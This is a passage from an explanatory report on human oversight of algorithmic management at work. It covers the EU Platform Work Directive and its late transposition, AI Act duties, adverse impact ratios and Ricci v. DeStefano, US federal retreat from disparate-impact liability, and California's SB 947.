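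The rule that a human must make the decision has none of Article 22's exceptions, so the platform cannot rely on the contract or the courier's consent to avoid it. But the rule sets no standard for how carefully the human must consider the case. The platform has arguably complied if an employee looked at three dots on a map and clicked "suspend". In Uber's case, the Amsterdam appeal court held that a "purely symbolic act" was not enough, and courts may well read the Directive the same way.

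The Directive is more demanding about the people who oversee and evaluate a platform's automated systems. They must have competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Most laws on human involvement lack this protection. However, it covers those "charged" with "oversight and evaluation", and does not clearly include the employee who decides on a suspension or the person who reviews it. Governments could remove the doubt by extending the protection to both.

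Wray reports that an expert group of the European Commission reads oversight here as "human-on-the-loop", in which people monitor the system and step in when necessary rather than approve every decision. For the evaluation every two years, the group suggests examining a representative sample of decisions. If twelve of the platform's roughly 600 suspensions came from closed streets and it examined 120 at random, it would expect to find two or three of the twelve, which are easy to dismiss as bad luck. It would do better to add every suspension that a reviewer overturned, because those files already contain the couriers' explanations. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed people's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can mean changing the system or ending its use.

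Wray also points out that a worker can ask for an explanation when the software has not visibly done anything. The Directive's preamble counts "the lack of a decision" as a decision. A courier whose account stays open but who stops receiving orders can therefore ask why.

A self-employed courier would have weaker rights before the loop. The platform must consult employees' representatives, but the representatives of self-employed couriers have fewer rights, limited to the protection of personal data. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, it must presume that the courier is an employee, though it can try to prove otherwise. The right to an explanation and review also excludes "business users" under a separate EU regulation, who can include self-employed people selling services to consumers through a platform. A self-employed courier would still have the right to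 have a human decide whether to suspend him.

Data protection authorities enforce these rules on algorithmic management where personal data are concerned, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### Four countries on time

A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until they do. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a EUobserver count cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive.

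Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. According to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026), the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had called on the government to produce one in time. The Commission can take late governments to the EU Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers, but a fine paid to the EU does not restore a courier's account. For now, couriers in most of the EU must rely on Article 22 and whatever their national labour law provides.

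Some workers could end up worse off. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The Directive bars governments from using it as grounds for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

Madata.GR's *Νέο νομοσχέδιο στη Βουλή για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πλατφόρμες εργασίας* (2026) reports that Greece's parliament had passed its bill by the afternoon of the deadline. Greece is missing from the count of four, perhaps because the Directive requires a law in force and not just a vote. Newpost's *Εργασία στις πλατφόρμες* (2026) describes consultation before a platform introduces or substantially changes a system, and joint inspections by the labour inspectorate and the data protection authority. Suspensions and terminations will be subject to "human control", which,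 depending on the law's exact wording, could mean less than having a human make the decision.

The Greek government has presented the law as reaching beyond platforms. iefimerida.gr's *Κεραμέως* (2026) reports that in November the labour minister spoke of setting rules for AI in the labour market, and Έθνος's *Νέο εργασιακό νομοσχέδιο* (2026) lists AI and platforms as separate subjects of the bill. But the duties Newpost describes fall on platforms. A Greek warehouse or bank would need to check the text to find out whether the law covers its own software.

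Spain already goes further on transparency, because its duty to disclose how algorithms work can apply to any employer that uses them in employment decisions (Parekh and Bell). Wray's guide urges unions to ask that the Directive's algorithmic rights cover all workers. That would end an odd distinction between a courier for an app, who has a right, without exceptions, to a human decision on his suspension, and a warehouse worker measured just as closely by software, who has to rely on Article 22.

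### Are the designers enough?

An employer might say that its system already contains human judgment. In the example, the platform's operations director chose the limits of three deliveries and 200 metres. She may have studied past thefts for weeks to set them, whereas the employee who approves a suspension might spend two minutes on it. Her rule also treats every courier alike. A manager who applies a written absence policy also relies on a judgment that someone else made earlier, yet nobody says that a machine made the decision.

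This is a good argument against treating software as if no people were behind it. The usual reply is that designers never see the individual. The director decided what should happen to couriers who fit a description, but she could not have decided whether this courier had stolen three meals, because the deliveries had not yet happened when she wrote the rule.

She could add an exception for closed streets, and every courier would benefit. But first she has to find out about the roadworks, which requires somebody to listen to a courier or read his file. The better she wants her rules to be, the more she depends on people who deal with individual cases.

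Her position is also unusually strong because she wrote the rule herself. With machine learning, designers choose the data and the thing to predict, and training produces the criteria. No one at Amazon decided that the word "women's" should count against an applicant. An employer that buys such a system relies on the judgment of designers at another company, who never met its workers and may not have considered the criteria either. The blueprint warns that managers may not fully understand or control software they bought.

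Designers can also judge badly. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders. The system reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when ill or on strike, and it was unlawful because it ignored the reasons for an absence. People had presumably chosen to count missed shifts, and the system applied their choice consistently.

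A human in the loop might not have helped those riders much, since riders lose access to better shifts gradually, and there may be no single decision for a person to make. A union could have raised the problem in one meeting before the system started. The Bologna case is a reason not to rely on designers alone, but also not to assume that having a person examine each case is always the solution.

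Neither the EU guidelines on Article 22 nor Britain's draft guidance accepts the designer argument for decisions with serious effects. The argument is much stronger for minor decisions. For example, nobody needs to consider which order a courier should collect, as long as someone checks whether the assignments add up to a fair income.

### Does one stage satisfy the principle?

A person in any of the four positions meets the literal requirement that a human take part "at some stage", but the principle also requires that someone be able to intervene when the outcome is unfair and that someone be accountable for it.

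| Position | Takes part | Can correct an unfair outcome | Can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | In choosing the rules | Only by preventing it | The rule, but not its use on one worker |
| In the loop | In each decision | Yes, before it takes effect | The individual decision |
| After the loop | Only if the worker asks | Yes, but often after the harm has begun | The result of the review |
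| Above the loop | In examining overall results | Mostly for future workers | Letting a bad pattern continue |

For dismissals and suspensions, a person in the loop comes closest to meeting all three parts alone. Some laws are meant to make that person more effective. California's SB 947, for example, calls for corroboration. But a person in the loop can't fix a bad rule, and the worker needs a way to challenge that person's mistakes. An employer should therefore also offer review on request and give someone the power to change the settings.

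Review after the loop can come close to a decision in the loop if the employer delays the decision's effect. Suppose a dismissal takes effect only after ten working days, and a worker who asks for a review within that time keeps her job until the review ends. The reviewer can then prevent the harm instead of trying to undo it. A delay would not suit a case where the platform has good reason to suspect a courier of theft, but most workers who miss a productivity target pose no such danger.

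Shifts and order assignments need a different combination of stages. There are too many for a person to consider each one, and most do little harm alone. Consultation on the rules, regular checks of the results and a review for anyone who complains can satisfy the principle without a human in the loop. The employer may still need an exception under Article 22 if the assignments together have a significant effect.

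Recruitment is the hardest case for the blueprint. An employer with thousands of applicants cannot easily put a person in the loop for all of them. Applicants are not yet employees, so the works council or union that the employer consults may have little reason to put their interests first. Many applicants never learn that software rejected them, so they do not ask for a review. Their best protection is someone above the loop who compares selection rates, reads a sample of rejected applications and has the authority to switch off the filter.

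## Stepping in when outcomes are unfair

To correct an unfair outcome, an employer needs a signal that fairness is at risk. The signal must reach a person who has the power to act and a deadline for doing so. Anyone who has already lost out then needs a remedy.

| Link | A courier loses his account by mistake | A filter rejects women more often than men |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | His complaint | A comparison of pass rates |
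| Person who receives it | A contact person or reviewer | Someone who sees the results for all applicants |
| Power to act | Reopening the account | Changing the filter or switching it off |
| Deadline | Days, because he is losing pay | Before the employer fills the vacancies |
| Remedy | His account and his lost earnings | A new look at the rejected applications, or compensation |

If each of these five links works 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of unfair outcomes end in a remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making one link perfect raises that share to just 41%. An employer gains little from training excellent reviewers if nobody reads the complaints.

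When companies subcontract work, there may be no one with the power to act on an unfair decision. Wray imagines a platform courier who is employed by an intermediary and wants a person to review an automated decision. His employer does not run the software, and the platform that runs it has no contract with him. The Platform Work Directive entitles him to the same protection as a courier with a direct contract, so Wray concludes that the two companies would have to share responsibility.

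The European Union's Directive also gives couriers some new ways to notice problems. Platforms must let them contact each other privately and may not monitor the messages. Five couriers may learn by talking that they all lost their accounts after delivering to the same closed street, a pattern none of them could have seen alone. On request, platforms must also tell authorities and couriers' representatives the average hours and income of regular workers. Platforms need not report these figures separately for men and women, so the figures can show that average income is falling without showing whether the fall is greater for one group.

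### One file or many

A reviewer can find wrong data or ignored circumstances by reading one person's file and talking to that person. But a system can apply its criteria correctly in every case and still reject one group far more often than another.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs at a company, and its screening software passes 60 of the men and 27 of the women. The software deducts points for any gap in employment longer than six months, and more women than men have such gaps because they were looking after children. A recruiter who re-reads a rejected application will confirm that the gap exists and find no error to correct.

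She would not notice anything odd about the number of women either. Women are 43% of the applicants and 47% of the people rejected (123 of 263). A batch of 20 rejected applications would contain 9.4 women on average, compared with 8.6 if the software passed men and women at the same rate, and nobody could detect that difference by reading.

The shortlist is more revealing, because only 31% of those who passed are women. But a recruiter can't interpret that figure without knowing the make-up of the whole applicant pool, and many employers keep data on sex and race from recruiters so that it doesn't influence them. It is therefore sensible for one person to read the applications and another to count the results by sex and race.

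At the men's pass rate, 45 women would have got through instead of 27, so 18 are missing from the shortlist. Nothing in the 123 rejected files shows which women they are.

### What a ratio of 0.60 means

Of the 200 men, 60 passed, or 30%, and of the 150 women, 27 passed, or 18%, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.60. American employers usually compare this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.80, a benchmark from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The company would reach the benchmark if 36 women passed.

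A ratio below 0.80 does not prove that the company broke the law. It helps a rejected applicant bring a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice because of its unequal effects. Such claims come under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, and have three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity.
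2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

At the second step, the company would have to justify deducting points for employment gaps, perhaps with evidence that people with them perform worse in the job.

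The ratio does not prove that the software treats men and women differently. Imagine that the 350 people had applied for two different jobs. For the first, 50 of 100 men and 15 of 30 women pass, a rate of 50% for both. For the second, 10 of 100 men and 12 of 120 women pass, a rate of 10% for both. The totals are still 60 men and 27 women, so the ratio is still 0.60, but only because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Whoever receives the signal should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before doing anything else.

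Chance can also produce a low ratio. If somebody handed out the 87 passes at random among the 350 applicants, women would get 27 or fewer in under 1% of tries, so chance is a poor explanation here. At a company a tenth of the size, where 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but random passes would give women three or fewer almost 40% of the time. One more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.89, so one person can determine whether a small employer meets the benchmark.

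Large numbers of applicants cause the opposite problem. If 6,000 of 20,000 men pass and 4,275 of 15,000 women do, the ratio is 0.95, well above 0.80. But chance would rarely produce even that small a gap with so many applicants, and 225 more women would have passed at the men's rate. Under the guidelines, a low ratio may mean little when the numbers are small, and a ratio above 0.80 can still show adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

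The benchmark is a bad guide to dismissals. If an employer dismisses 2% of men and 3% of women in a year, women are 50% more likely to lose their jobs. But 98% of men and 97% of women keep their jobs, so the ratio of retention rates is 0.99. For rare and serious outcomes, an employer should compare the rates of the bad outcome.

Frequent checks catch problems sooner but also produce more false alarms. A company that tests its results every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if its software is unbiased. Comparing several racial groups as well as men and women raises that chance further. The risk of false alarms is a reason to investigate before switching anything off, but not to check less often.

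### Four ways to respond

The company can have a recruiter re-examine the rejected applications. At three minutes each, reading all 263 would take about 13 hours. If the recruiter restores 15 women and eight men, the pass rates become 28% for women and 34% for men, and the ratio rises to 0.82. This helps applicants who have already been rejected, as long as the jobs are still open, but the software will reject the same kinds of people next month.

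Changing the threshold affects everyone who applies from then on. With a lower pass mark for all applicants, 90 men and 54 women might pass, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.80. The company would have 144 people to interview instead of 87. If it has time for only 87 interviews, it must choose among them another way, and the disparity may reappear at that stage.

The company would do better to look for the cause. Suppose it finds that gaps in employment do not predict job performance. It stops deducting points for them and keeps the number of interviews at 87, of which 52 now go to men and 35 to women. The ratio is 0.90, and the software probably selects better candidates than before. But at least eight men who would have passed under the old settings no longer do, and their position matters under American law.

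Suspending the software stops further harm while people look for the cause. Reading all 350 applications by hand would take 17.5 hours, which this company can manage. An employer with 35,000 applications would need 1,750 hours, so it has to prepare a fallback in advance, such as an older version of the filter or a lottery for interview places. Recruiters can be biased too, so going back to them does not guarantee a fairer result.

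Once other people have been hired, compensation may be the only remedy left, and it is hard to calculate when nobody can identify the 18 women missing from the shortlist. If one in ten people on the shortlist gets a job, the women as a group lost 1.8 jobs. At €30,000 a year per job, that is €54,000 for one year, or €439 for each of the 123 rejected women. Most of them would receive money for a job they would not have got, while the one or two who would have been hired would receive a tiny fraction of what they lost. Reviewing the applications again while the jobs are still open would help those one or two far more.

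### European duties to change or suspend a system

Article 10(3) of the Platform Work Directive applies when decisions have infringed workers' rights or when a platform's oversight reveals "a high risk of discrimination at work". The platform cannot wait for proof that discrimination has happened. It must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, "if appropriate" by modifying the system or discontinuing its use.

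The article sets no deadline for this, and the words "if appropriate" leave the platform much discretion. Its wording also concerns the future. For people who have already lost out, Article 11 requires a platform to offer adequate compensation if it can no longer correct a decision that infringed their rights.

The platform must give workers' representatives information on the evaluation, and couriers and authorities can ask for it. Unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can take part in legal proceedings for workers, and courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Penalties under national law must take into account how many workers the infringement affected, so a faulty system should cost the platform more than a single bad decision.

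A platform may lack the data to find discrimination. Article 7 forbids it from using its automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, disability or state of health from personal data. The ban protects couriers from profiling, but a platform that does not know its workers' ethnic origins cannot calculate an adverse impact ratio for ethnic groups. Article 7 does not list sex, so comparing men and women is easier. To learn workers' ethnic origins, the platform might run a voluntary survey under the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, although those who answer may not be typical.

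Article 26 of the AI Act applies to deployers of high-risk systems, so it would cover the recruitment software in the example. The employer must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority (the regulator responsible for such products) without undue delay. It must also immediately report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

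This duty is firmer than the Directive's because the employer has no discretion over suspension once the risk exists, but it is hard to decide when it does. The AI Act takes its idea of risk from product safety law, where the test is whether a danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. That test works for an overheating toaster but gives an employer little help with a ratio of 0.60, and the Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. Employers should decide in advance what result will lead them to suspend a system, because a manager with vacancies to fill will be tempted to call almost any ratio acceptable.

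Employers must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. An employer that examines its results once a year might find a disparity in January's hiring after deleting the logs that could explain it. Such an employer should keep its logs longer or examine its results more often. These duties will not apply to employment systems until December 2027.

### California's rules on testing

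California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's regulations on employment discrimination, adopted rules on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. These rules are separate from the state's privacy regulations and make clear that an employer breaks the state's existing anti-discrimination law if it uses an automated system that discriminates against applicants or employees on a protected ground. Companies that screen applicants for an employer can count as its agents. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years.

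The rules do not require anyone to test a system or have a person review its decisions, but they make testing relevant in discrimination claims. The evidence can include whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what the results were and how the employer responded.

An employer that finds a ratio of 0.60 and does nothing is worse off than one that traces the cause and changes the software. It may even be worse off than one that never tested, because its own report shows that it knew about the problem. But failing to test can also count against an employer.

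### Ricci v. DeStefano

In the United States, unlike in much of the world, an employer that discovers an unequal effect must consider whether fixing it is legal. The leading case is about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, who took promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacancies, and all ten were white.

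The city discarded these results because it feared that minority candidates would sue if it based promotions on them. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued the city. One of them, Frank Ricci, has dyslexia and had paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape.

In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which was intentional discrimination unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Low ratios were not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority found no strong evidence of either.

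Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the city had good cause to doubt its exams. The written part counted for 60% of the score because an old union agreement required it, not because anyone had shown that the written part identified good officers. Other cities tested candidates in simulated emergencies and had less unequal results. In her view, an employer that has reason to think its test is flawed should be free to replace it, and nobody had a vested right to promotion.

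Both sides have a point. Losing a promotion because too many of those who passed were white is hard on people who studied for months. But an employer that gathers strong evidence against its own exam would probably also be supplying that evidence to anyone who wanted to sue over earlier rounds.

The ruling leaves employers more freedom before a test than after it. The Court said that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. But it may not set the criteria, see the results and then cancel them for racial reasons without the necessary evidence. Congress had already banned employers in 1991 from adjusting scores or using different pass marks by race or sex. The screening example involves sex rather than race, but a federal appeals court extended the reasoning in Ricci to sex in 2011.

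| Response to the 0.60 ratio | Position under American law |
|---|---|
| Read all 263 rejected applications again | Low risk, because every rejected applicant gets the same treatment |
| Read only the women's applications again | Risky, because it treats applicants differently by sex |
| Lower the pass mark for women only | The 1991 Act forbids it |
| Cancel the results after seeing who passed | Needs a strong basis in evidence |
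| Stop deducting points for gaps before the next round, because they do not predict performance | Lower risk, though a man who fails may still question the motive |

The eight men who would have passed under the old settings have a much better case if the company changes the settings after telling them they are on the shortlist. If it changes them before the next round, it has no results to take away. Employers should therefore test software on past applications before using it to make decisions, and write down why they changed each criterion.

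### Federal policy on disparate impact

The Trump administration wants to go much further than Ricci. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has decided to stop investigating disparate-impact claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

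The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made the legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued on 9 June 2026. The opinion claims that nearly every job requirement has unequal effects on some group, so employers who can be liable for those effects regardless of intent have a reason to hire by race to even out their numbers. It argues that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, it also forbids laws that push employers to do so. It concludes that disparate-impact liability is lawful only as a way to expose practices that were probably intentional discrimination.

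This reading changes each step of a claim. The applicant must show that the practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. The applicant must then prove that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. Under this test, the company could probably defend its deduction for employment gaps by saying that recent experience is useful.

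The worry about quotas is reasonable. A company that compares enough groups will eventually find a ratio below 0.80, and the easiest way to improve a ratio is to favour the group with the lower rate. But the proposed remedy is hard to reconcile with the statute. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good intentions do not excuse a test that shuts out Black workers and has no significant relation to the job. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel reads "necessity" as covering anything "rational, convenient, or helpful", which removes most of the word's meaning.

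A test based on intention also works badly for software like Amazon's recruitment tool, which had no intentions. If liability depends on evidence that somebody meant to discriminate, a company that buys a biased filter and never examines the results is unlikely to be held liable.

The opinion also seems to create conflicting legal risks for employers. It accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact is a sign of discrimination, but it treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer whose filter has a ratio of 0.60 could face trouble both for keeping it and for switching to an equally accurate one with a ratio of 0.90. Its safest course is to have a further reason for the switch, such as better predictions of performance.

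The opinion does not bind courts, but Crowell & Moring expects employers to use its arguments when workers sue them. The statute is unchanged for now. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

The four-fifths guideline has less official standing than the statute because it is only a rule of thumb shared by federal agencies, and some of those agencies are now abandoning it. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* explains that this change has limited effect on private employers. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November that would withdraw its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To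 Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Such dates often slip, so an employer should check for a published rule before assuming that the guidelines are still in place or have been withdrawn. Courts may keep using the guidelines' methods after a withdrawal because they have used them for decades.

Employers have already lost some protection for correcting disparities. In July the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and an employer can no longer defend itself by showing that it relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

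The government is also giving up one of its own sources of information about unfair outcomes. Since 1966 large companies have had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year by job category. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending this requirement, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that it voted two to one to do so on 8 December. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena figures during an investigation. Kotagal replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would make it harder to prove. A subpoena helps only when investigators already have a reason to look at a company, and the annual reports often gave them one. But the reports would not have exposed the filter in the example, because they covered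 employees and not rejected applicants.

Employers still have reasons to collect workforce data. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that the data can help employers defend against claims, though it can also hurt their defense. Some states may also require it. Reed Smith's *DOJ Shifts Stance on Disparate Impact* warns employers who are tempted to cut back on four-fifths calculations that they still face legal risk even with less federal scrutiny.

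The National Law Review advises companies to keep analysing their data, but through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. This is prudent for a company that may face lawsuits from rejected women, rejected men or both. It also means the 123 women are unlikely to learn the ratio. But a company that wants credit for its testing in a Californian court will have to show the court its results.

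## How a human requirement differs from a ban on automation

Legislators can ban a use of software in employment decisions outright, or they can forbid employers to rely on software alone. They can also allow automated decisions as long as a person will reconsider the case on request, or as long as the employer discloses or audits the software it uses. Only an outright ban takes a tool away from employers, but headlines often use the word "ban" for laws that add a person to the process and let employers keep using the software.

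### One tool under four rules

Suppose a call centre uses software to score each of its 2,000 agents from 0 to 100 every month. The score combines call length, customer ratings and the software's estimate of how calm the agent sounds. The software recommends dismissing any agent who scores below 40 three months in a row, which results in 60 recommendations a year.

| Rule | Example | What the call centre may do | Who considers the agent's case |
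|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids a use | EU AI Act, on inferring emotions at work | It must remove the calmness measure | A manager's approval makes no difference |
| Forbids sole reliance | California's SB 947 | It may dismiss on the score if a person corroborates the decision | Someone, before every dismissal |
| Requires review on request | United Kingdom since 2026 | It may let the software dismiss | Someone, afterwards, if the agent asks |
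| Requires disclosure or an audit | Illinois, on telling workers about AI | It may let the software dismiss once it has told the staff | Possibly nobody |

The rules create very different amounts of human work. If checking a recommendation properly takes an hour, the Californian rule requires 60 hours of work a year. In Britain, if 20 of the 60 agents ask for a review and each review takes 90 minutes, the company spends 30 hours. Disclosure only requires writing the notice. The European prohibition needs no reviewers, but the company loses a third of the score it paid for.

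### When a manager's approval changes nothing

The EU's AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer emotions except on medical or safety grounds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*). The prohibition has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In the EU, the call centre could not keep its calmness measure even if a manager listened to every call and approved every score. It could still score agents on call length and customer ratings, because the prohibition concerns emotions, not scoring in general.

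Lawyers can dispute the scope of a prohibition too. The AI Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that checks an agent's typed messages for anger probably falls outside the ban. Under the Act's preamble, physical states such as fatigue are not emotions, so a camera that detects when a lorry driver is falling asleep may be allowed. AB 1883, a California bill from the same session as SB 947, also concerns emotion inference at work. Employers in California should check its status and final wording before buying anything like the calmness measure.

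A ban is easier to enforce than a human requirement. If the law bans an automated measure of calmness, an inspector only has to show that the measure is in use. To prove that review was nominal under a human requirement, the inspector has to reconstruct what a reviewer did with each file.

### What SB 947 leaves in use

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The final text does not require workers' consent, although the summary above it on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 947* (2026), says employers need consent to use these systems for discipline. Under the law, the call centre can keep its software and can even give the score more weight than anything else in a dismissal. The title of CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a briefing from an employers'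 law firm, describes the law better than the word "ban" does.

The legislature did not set out to remove the software. Before a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) described systems that find hidden patterns at a scale no human could match, and said the danger lies in using them for life-changing decisions without proper oversight.

SB 947 does forbid a few uses outright. An employer may not use a system to break labour, safety or civil rights law, or to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability. It also may not use one to predict that a worker will exercise a legal right and then punish her for it. Otherwise, the law regulates only how employers use a system's output in discipline and dismissal. This law would not stop the call centre from letting software reject job applicants, set shifts or withhold bonuses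 without human involvement.

The broad definition of an automated decision system covers any process derived from statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. It excludes databases and calculators. An employer whose tool adds up idle minutes, as Amazon's did at Staten Island, might argue that the tool is a calculator. That argument is much weaker if the tool also identifies a "top offender", because that is a classification.

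### "Solely" and "primarily"

An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision and the employee must receive a notice. If the employer relies on the output to a lesser extent, the law requires neither corroboration nor notice.

An employer that relies solely on a system also relies on it primarily, and has skipped the required corroboration. The rule against sole reliance therefore covers almost nothing that the corroboration rule would miss. Employers need to know where primary reliance begins, but the law does not define it. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, written for employers about an earlier bill that also used "solely" and "primarily", objected that nobody had explained the tipping point between the two.

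Suppose the call centre weights the software's score at 40% in a dismissal decision, and the supervisor's evaluation and the attendance record at 30% each. If "primarily" means more than any other factor, as in New York City's rules on hiring tools, the company relies primarily on the score. If "primarily" means more than half, the company does not, and owes the agent nothing under SB 947.

Another difficulty is whether the law covers software that only selects whom to investigate. A manager might listen to ten recorded calls for each of the 60 agents on the software's list and dismiss 25 of them for rudeness. The company would say that it relied on the recordings. But if the manager listened to nobody else's calls, and equally rude colleagues with better scores kept their jobs, none of the 25 would have lost theirs without the software. The law refers to relying on an output "to make" the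 decision, which suggests that the main evidence counts and not how the employer chose whom to investigate. On that reading, the 25 dismissals would not require notice.

The law handles some of this uncertainty through the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. A cautious employer will therefore corroborate borderline cases too. But the provision is carelessly drafted, because the employee's side must show that the system was used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the employer must defend a "disciplinary or termination decision". "Deactivation" is left over from an earlier draft. An employer could argue that the burden never shifts in an ordinary dismissal, but a court would probably reject this because the second half of the sentence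 would then make no sense.

### Corroborating a score with the data behind it

Summaries of SB 947 differ on what the reviewer must look at because the rule changed before the bill became law. In the June version, according to a California Legislature analysis, the reviewer had to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. In the version that became law, the reviewer may corroborate the decision using data "collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output" or other relevant information. The reviewer may therefore rely on the system's own data alone.

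Under the law, other supporting information "may include" supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. CDF Labor Law tells employers that a manager "will need to review" these, which is good advice but goes further than the law's wording.

The change matters because finding different mistakes requires looking in different places. Suppose 18 of the call centre's 60 recommendations are wrong. In three, the software miscalculated the score. In five, it used another agent's calls. In the other ten, the score didn't account for the agent working on the complaints line, where calls are long and customers are already angry.

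A reviewer who recalculates the score from the same call lengths and ratings will find the three miscalculations. She may also find the five mix-ups if the data include who took each call. But she will miss the problem with the ten agents on the complaints line unless the data include their assignments. She will correctly confirm that their calls were long and their ratings poor. A conversation with a supervisor would have revealed that they were handling complaints.

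Under a stricter reading of the text, the reviewer must corroborate "the decision", not just the output, and a decision to dismiss needs more support than a correctly calculated score. Data showing that an agent's calls average eleven minutes support her score, but do not by themselves show that she deserves to lose her job. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the law, could adopt this reading. However, another sentence of the law and the required notice both refer to corroborating the output, which weighs against the stricter reading.

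The employer may not use the output for the decision if it cannot corroborate the output or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. "Incomplete" and "misleading" would cover the complaints line well. But this prohibition depends on the reviewer's conclusions, and a reviewer who never asks about assignments will not reach any conclusions about them. An employer that wants to dismiss people quickly has a reason to keep the reviewer from asking.

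The bar also applies only to the output, not to the dismissal itself. Most California employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason or without stating one. An employer that fails to corroborate a score can disregard it and dismiss the agent anyway. To win, the employee's side would have to show that the score was still the real reason.

Larger companies have a separate incentive to look beyond the system's data. SB 947 leaves in place the state's privacy regulations, which exempt a business from their rules on automated decisions only if its reviewer also analyses any other relevant information. A company whose reviewer only recalculates the score could comply with SB 947 and still be subject to those rules.

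### What the employee learns and who can sue

An employer that relied primarily on an automated system to make a decision must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must be in plain language and in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. In it, the employer must tell her that it relied primarily on a system, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate.

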